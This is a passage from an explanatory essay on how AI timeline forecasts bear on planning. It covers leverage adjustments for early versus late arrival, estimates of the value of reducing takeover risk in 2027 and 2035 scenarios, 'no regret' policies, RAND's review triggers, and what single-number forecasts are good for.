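Without the leverage adjustment, starting work at once scores 60 for the years to 2036, and the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. With the adjustment, starting at once scores 87 and the degree about 60. An adjustment much smaller than 3 would also change the answer, because starting at once wins whenever work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. Multiplier says its leverage figures may be "totally wrong", since they come from a 2024 survey on a slightly different question. In this example, the choice depends more on the size of the leverage adjustment than on whether the forecast is a median or a distribution.

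Multiplier borrows two of Greenblatt's reasons for giving early arrival years more leverage. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, and those who do work on it can be more precise because they probably know which companies, technical methods and political leaders will matter. Ord accepts that AI safety is more neglected now, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He argues for planning for late arrival because some work compounds. For example, more than 10,000 people have joined Giving What We Can, the charity movement he and William MacAskill founded in 2009. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

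Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, adds that preventing AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. They roughly estimate that a future without AI takeover is 30–50% more valuable if AI research is fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027. They think early automation makes it more likely that a handful of people will seize power. On these estimates, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

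The note still suggests that experienced safety researchers and policymakers who can start now should probably focus on the shorter timelines, where they may be able to reduce the risk by more than enough to make up the difference. Funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, because large sums take time to spend well. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing AI-assisted coups, should tentatively plan for later dates. It also says that a slightly different model, or estimates made on a different day, could easily have made the 2027 future the most valuable.

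Two people with the same forecast may have good reason to plan for different dates. Delaney suggests that employees of leading AI companies focus on scenarios where advanced AI arrives very early, and that high-school students focus on later arrival. A single median date for the field would hide this division of labor, even if everyone agreed on the forecast.

### Policies that work at any date

Another response is to look for policies that would be useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040. *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, lists several such "no regret" measures, including independent testing of AI systems, better government monitoring of the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies.

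Some campaigners for a pause in frontier AI development go further and say that the danger is already clear enough to act on, and that a strategy that changes with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. The argument is strong for anyone who already has a robust proposal. But even campaigners for a pause have to decide whether to focus on the current government or build support for a later one, which depends partly on when the important decisions will be made.

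Clark doubts that no-regret measures would be enough if powerful AI arrived by 2027. The date matters most for stronger measures, which could be valuable if AI came soon but harmful if it came much later. These might include extreme security at AI companies, mandatory testing by outsiders before release, and dramatic public warnings about specific misuses. If AI came much later, the security and testing rules would have slowed development and might have provoked a backlash, while the warnings might have made people less willing to believe future warnings.

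RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models largely drafted and researchers revised, argues that preparing too little could leave a government with dangerous systems and no safeguards, while preparing too much could burden small companies and discourage useful research. The harm from preparing too much is easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that never happened. Taken to extremes, the argument that it is better to be safe could justify almost any spending.

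The report recommends separating policies that are useful in every scenario from those that assume a particular timeline, and deciding in advance what evidence should lead to a review. Possible triggers include AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or AI doing more than half of AI research. Governments should base security measures on what AI can demonstrably do, even before companies release it, but they can adjust labor policy as jobs and wages change. They still need to prepare unemployment insurance and retraining programs beforehand, because these take years to set up.

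Triggers spare a government from choosing one date, but they don't guarantee that it will act. The report notes that AI has already passed professional exams and quickly mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone has dramatically changed policy. It therefore recommends using such indicators to guide regular reviews rather than to set off automatic responses.

### What single numbers are good for

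Single numbers are still useful for tracking changes in opinion. The RAND report describes specific predicted dates as a weak signal but the general shift toward earlier dates as a strong one, because the shift appears in surveys, forecasting platforms and models. A forecaster who reports the same statistic for the same milestone, under the same assumptions, can show a change of view with one number. Readers can miss a change in the width of the forecast this way, as happened with the Metaculus range, but few would compare two full curves every month.

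One number also makes disagreements easy to find. If one person's median is 2030 and another's is 2050, they know they have something to discuss, even if they turn out to disagree only about the tail. A median of 2030 also commits a forecaster to even odds of arrival by then, whereas a forecast of anywhere from three to a hundred years can hardly be wrong. A probability of arrival by 2030 commits the forecaster equally well and is more useful to someone deciding whether to prepare for early arrival.

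A shared number can also help people coordinate. The RAND report gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a common target, which let companies, investors and governments plan together. Gordon Moore said it became more or less self-fulfilling, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. A widely shared date for AGI could help governments and safety researchers prepare in time, but it could also attract investment that makes AGI arrive sooner.
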